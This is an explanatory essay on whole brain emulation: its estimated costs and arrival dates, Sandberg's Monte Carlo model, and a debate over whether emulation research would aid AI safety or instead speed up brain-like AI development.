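Long projects are also exposed to many budget decisions. If a 30-year project had a 3% chance of losing its funding each year, the chance that it would survive to the end would be

0.97³⁰ ≈ 40%.

The largest existing projects have either been abandoned or fallen far short of their original aims. Another team can sometimes continue an abandoned project if somebody has kept the data.

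### Current estimates of cost and date

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years, with $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and better tracing software. He gives these estimates for complete emulations in Asimov Press:

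| Brain | Cost | Date | If things go badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or zebrafish larva | About $100 million | Three to eight years from now | Not given |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Ten times the cost, ten years later |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

Each estimate depends on success with the smaller brains. Schons also expects the first human model to be generic, because it will combine data from many people. A copy of one person, with their memories and character, would come later.

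The figure for humans depends on costs falling a long way. Schons calculates that at today's prices for microscopes and storage, the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion, even with proofreading almost fully automated. For the map to cost a billion dollars, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent, while proofreading a single mouse neuron now costs about $1,000.

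Robert McIntyre of Nectome was much more optimistic. In a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), he discussed uploading a human brain within five years and said that a scan of every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. More than three years later, the largest human sample that anyone has mapped at this resolution is about a millionth of a brain.

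Money is a bigger obstacle than the table suggests. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $500 million a year, of which probably only tens of millions go to emulation. At $30 million a year, the mouse emulation would take 33 years to fund, and a $30 billion human emulation would take 1,000.

### Sandberg's model of arrival dates

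Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to turn guesses like these into probabilities. His model treats emulation as possible once three things exist: affordable computers, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. The arrival date T is therefore the latest of three dates:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

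Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. Each run randomly chose the level of detail an emulation needs, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for the price of computing. It also chose a year between 2014 and 2044 for serious scanning research to begin. Scanning then took about ten years on average, and the time for neuroscience varied much more widely. He repeated the runs with a second set of historical computing prices.

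| | Main price data | Second price data |
|---|---|---|
| Computers never become good enough | 20% of runs | 51% of runs |
| Median arrival, if it arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053 to 2080 | 2047 to 2074 |
| Arrival before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |

The median still looks reasonable, since it falls within Schons's range. But Sandberg warns that the results mostly reflect his own guesses. The model also leaves out the possibilities that the neuroscience problem has no solution and that funding stops before anyone finds one, so the fact that 80% of runs succeed doesn't mean that emulation has an 80% chance of success.

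Hardware now looks less likely to be the last technology ready. If the estimated 2026 running cost of $350 million a year is right, Sandberg's largest budget would already pay for running a fairly detailed emulation for nearly three years. Hardware could still be the obstacle if emulations need far more detail, such as individual proteins.

The order in which hardware and neuroscience become ready affects how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, researchers will have emulated smaller animals years earlier, so everyone can see human emulation coming. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough could follow decades of apparent stagnation, when few people outside the field are paying attention.

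### Whether AI will speed emulation up

As of the end of 2026, AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) now looks much closer than a human emulation.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, reports that experts expect human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and that by that they usually mean a model that runs for a few seconds. The memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

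AI helps with emulation, most obviously in tracing neurons. But much of the work is physical, and Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across dozens of sequential steps. Suppose a project needs ten years of computing and analysis followed by ten years of laboratory work. If AI makes the computing and analysis 100 times faster, the total falls from 20 years to 10.1, which is less than twice as fast.

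The memo estimates how long the physical work would take even with AI that was better than people at everything else. A team would have to wait months for cultured neurons to mature and spend several weeks preparing a human brain chemically. It would also want to scan and test at least one mouse first. Scanning a human brain in a year would require about 16,000 microscopes of a kind that manufacturers now produce by the hundred. If every step worked the first time, the whole process might take six months and cost $10 billion, but it is more likely to take over a year.

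Advanced AI could also remove much of the motive to finish. The chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, so an investor who wants useful work will choose the AI. A patient who wants to survive as an emulation would still have a reason to pay, and AI might make the world rich enough to afford emulation.

Whole brain emulation is expected to arrive after AGI unless governments stop AI development for a long time. Arriving later is a failure only for people who wanted emulations to make AI safer.

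### The case for getting emulation first

Salamon and Carl Shulman made that case before the recent progress in AI. They thought emulation would probably improve humanity's chances, because people understand human minds better than they would understand a new kind of AI and could prepare rules and safeguards. Faster computers make dangerous AI easier to build, but they would also speed up emulated researchers. To those researchers, the computers would not seem to be getting faster, so they would have more time to keep track of the danger.

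Salamon was least sure that anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and all three also help people build brain-like AI. Money spent on speeding up emulation could therefore speed up brain-like AI too.

As AGI began to look closer, some people became interested in speeding up emulation. The Foresight Institute says this works only if AGI is not too close, a concerted effort can make emulation arrive much sooner, and that effort creates no new dangers. The first condition now looks doubtful, and the second depends on funding that nobody has offered.

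### Why partial success might be worse than none

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, argues that the third condition fails too. He thinks a true human emulation would be very valuable, because it could make itself more intelligent and might then prevent an AI catastrophe, but he objects to the research that comes before it.

Some parts and processes of the brain are much easier to copy than others, so researchers will have partial emulations, which reproduce some of what makes brains intelligent, long before they can emulate a whole person. A partial emulation could be useful without being able to speak or think. For example, AI developers might be able to build a better learning system from an accurate model of how one neuron changes over days.

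Developers could take an emulated mouse cortex, make it many times larger and train it to do profitable work. They would not care whether the result was a faithful emulation, and it might be very capable without having a mouse's motives or a human's. They would learn how to do this from gap-filling, because an emulation project would already be using machine learning to make incomplete brain models work.

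Benson-Tilsen concludes that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would do harm, and that a project which makes progress will probably stop somewhere in that range. His reasoning is also a problem for the hope that emulations could protect us from AI. They could do so only if they had some ability that AI still lacked. A project would have to get that ability working in a computer before it finished copying the person, and somebody else could then take it.

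Secrecy might prevent this, but it would have to last for decades in a project with thousands of staff and suppliers. A team could also try to copy the brain without understanding any of it, but in practice it would have to test its models on small pieces of brain, and a method for copying a whole cortex would also work on a small part of it.

Such work already has buyers. Flourish, a company that reportedly has $500 million in funding, employs neuroscientists who want to find the brain's core algorithm. Astera Neuro has similar plans and a similar amount of money.

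### Reasons to expect less harm

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, agrees that a project aiming at a complete human emulation would probably do harm. But he wants researchers to map whole brains, because he thinks the maps would help safety much more than they would help AI developers.

His argument depends on a division within the brain. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which is what AI developers want. Scientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and mapped a cubic millimetre of it in detail, so mapping the rest of it would add little. A map also records only one moment. It might show what an animal knows, but developers need to know how the animal works out something new.

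The drives behind kindness, loneliness and anger are different, because they depend on thousands of little-studied groups of neurons. A whole-brain map would show which groups to study first. AI developers don't need to understand these drives to make a system powerful, so they are unlikely to work them out on their own, but someone trying to give an AI humane motives might need that knowledge badly. Byrnes hopes for a basic human map by 2040 or 2050.

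Benson-Tilsen accepts that a map alone would not produce an emulation, and he isn't sure it would help AI developers. He also doubts that it would do much for safety. He thinks nobody can understand what a very intelligent mind will end up wanting without also understanding how its intelligence works, and he considers knowledge of how it works dangerous.

*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a Carboncopies workshop at which Koene and Sandberg concluded that emulation may not teach AI researchers very much. A team could in principle copy neurons accurately without learning why the network they form is intelligent. Koene had opened the workshop, though, by worrying that brain research might supply the missing insight for superintelligent AI.

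Their conclusion fits a project that goes straight from scan to emulation better than it fits a real one. A real project would spend decades collecting expensive data from flies, mice and monkeys, and someone would very likely use the data for something else in the meantime. At the workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, suggested that there might also be a dangerous "uncanny valley" of capable emulations that aren't quite human, in which giving up some humanity brings an advantage.

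The record so far favours the people who expect little harm. The Human Brain Project spent part of its money on brain-inspired chips and AI, and today's leading AI systems draw very little on that work. Benson-Tilsen replies that neuroscience has not yet advanced far enough to offer ideas worth taking. That may be true, in which case the record is weak evidence about the effects of a project that came close to succeeding.

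### How much AI would speed up

The 2026 memo tries to put a number on the spillover from a $100 million investment in emulation. Its author goes through the main advances in AI since the 1950s and finds that neuroscience clearly contributed to only two, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used to recognise images. From this and from research budgets, the memo estimates that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of current AI progress. The investment equals about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, so it would bring AI forward by

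3% × 7% × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days.

The memo's range is 0.2 to 4 days. It also estimates that the same money would make emulation arrive only about a week sooner after AGI, so by these estimates both the danger and the safety benefit are tiny.

This is a reasonable estimate for a small grant, but it treats emulation research as average neuroscience, while Benson-Tilsen is worried about the rare project that works. If a project had a 2% chance of finding something that brought AGI forward by five years (both numbers are invented), the average effect would be 0.02 × 5 years, or about 37 days. The small-grant result also doesn't carry over to a full human project, for which the original estimate's arithmetic would give an effect of about eight months at $30 billion.

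### The underlying disagreement

Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes agree about most of the biology. They differ more about how long the world has before AGI and how to use that time. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and that treaties and social pressure could delay it substantially. On this view, every new idea about intelligence risks shortening a delay that might be long. Using rough numbers, he said he wouldn't shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of making AI safe within a decade.

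Byrnes thinks AGI will probably come sooner and doubts that anyone can stop researchers from trying new ideas on small computers. He would therefore accept a small risk of speeding up AI in return for knowledge that could make it safer. The memo predicts that AGI will come sooner still, and that emulation research will therefore have little effect either way.

Recent progress supports the shorter estimates of the time to human-level AI. If AI reaches human level without help from neuroscience, partial emulations will contribute little more to AI development. A long pause in AI development would change this by giving researchers time to develop emulation, but partial emulations would also be among the most likely ways to break the pause.

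Harmful spillover is plausible from a large project that gets most of the way to a human emulation, and speculative from wiring maps and small-animal work at today's level of funding. The most sensitive results would probably be accurate rules for how the cortex learns over hours and days. A project can't leave these rules out, because without them its emulation couldn't learn over those timescales.
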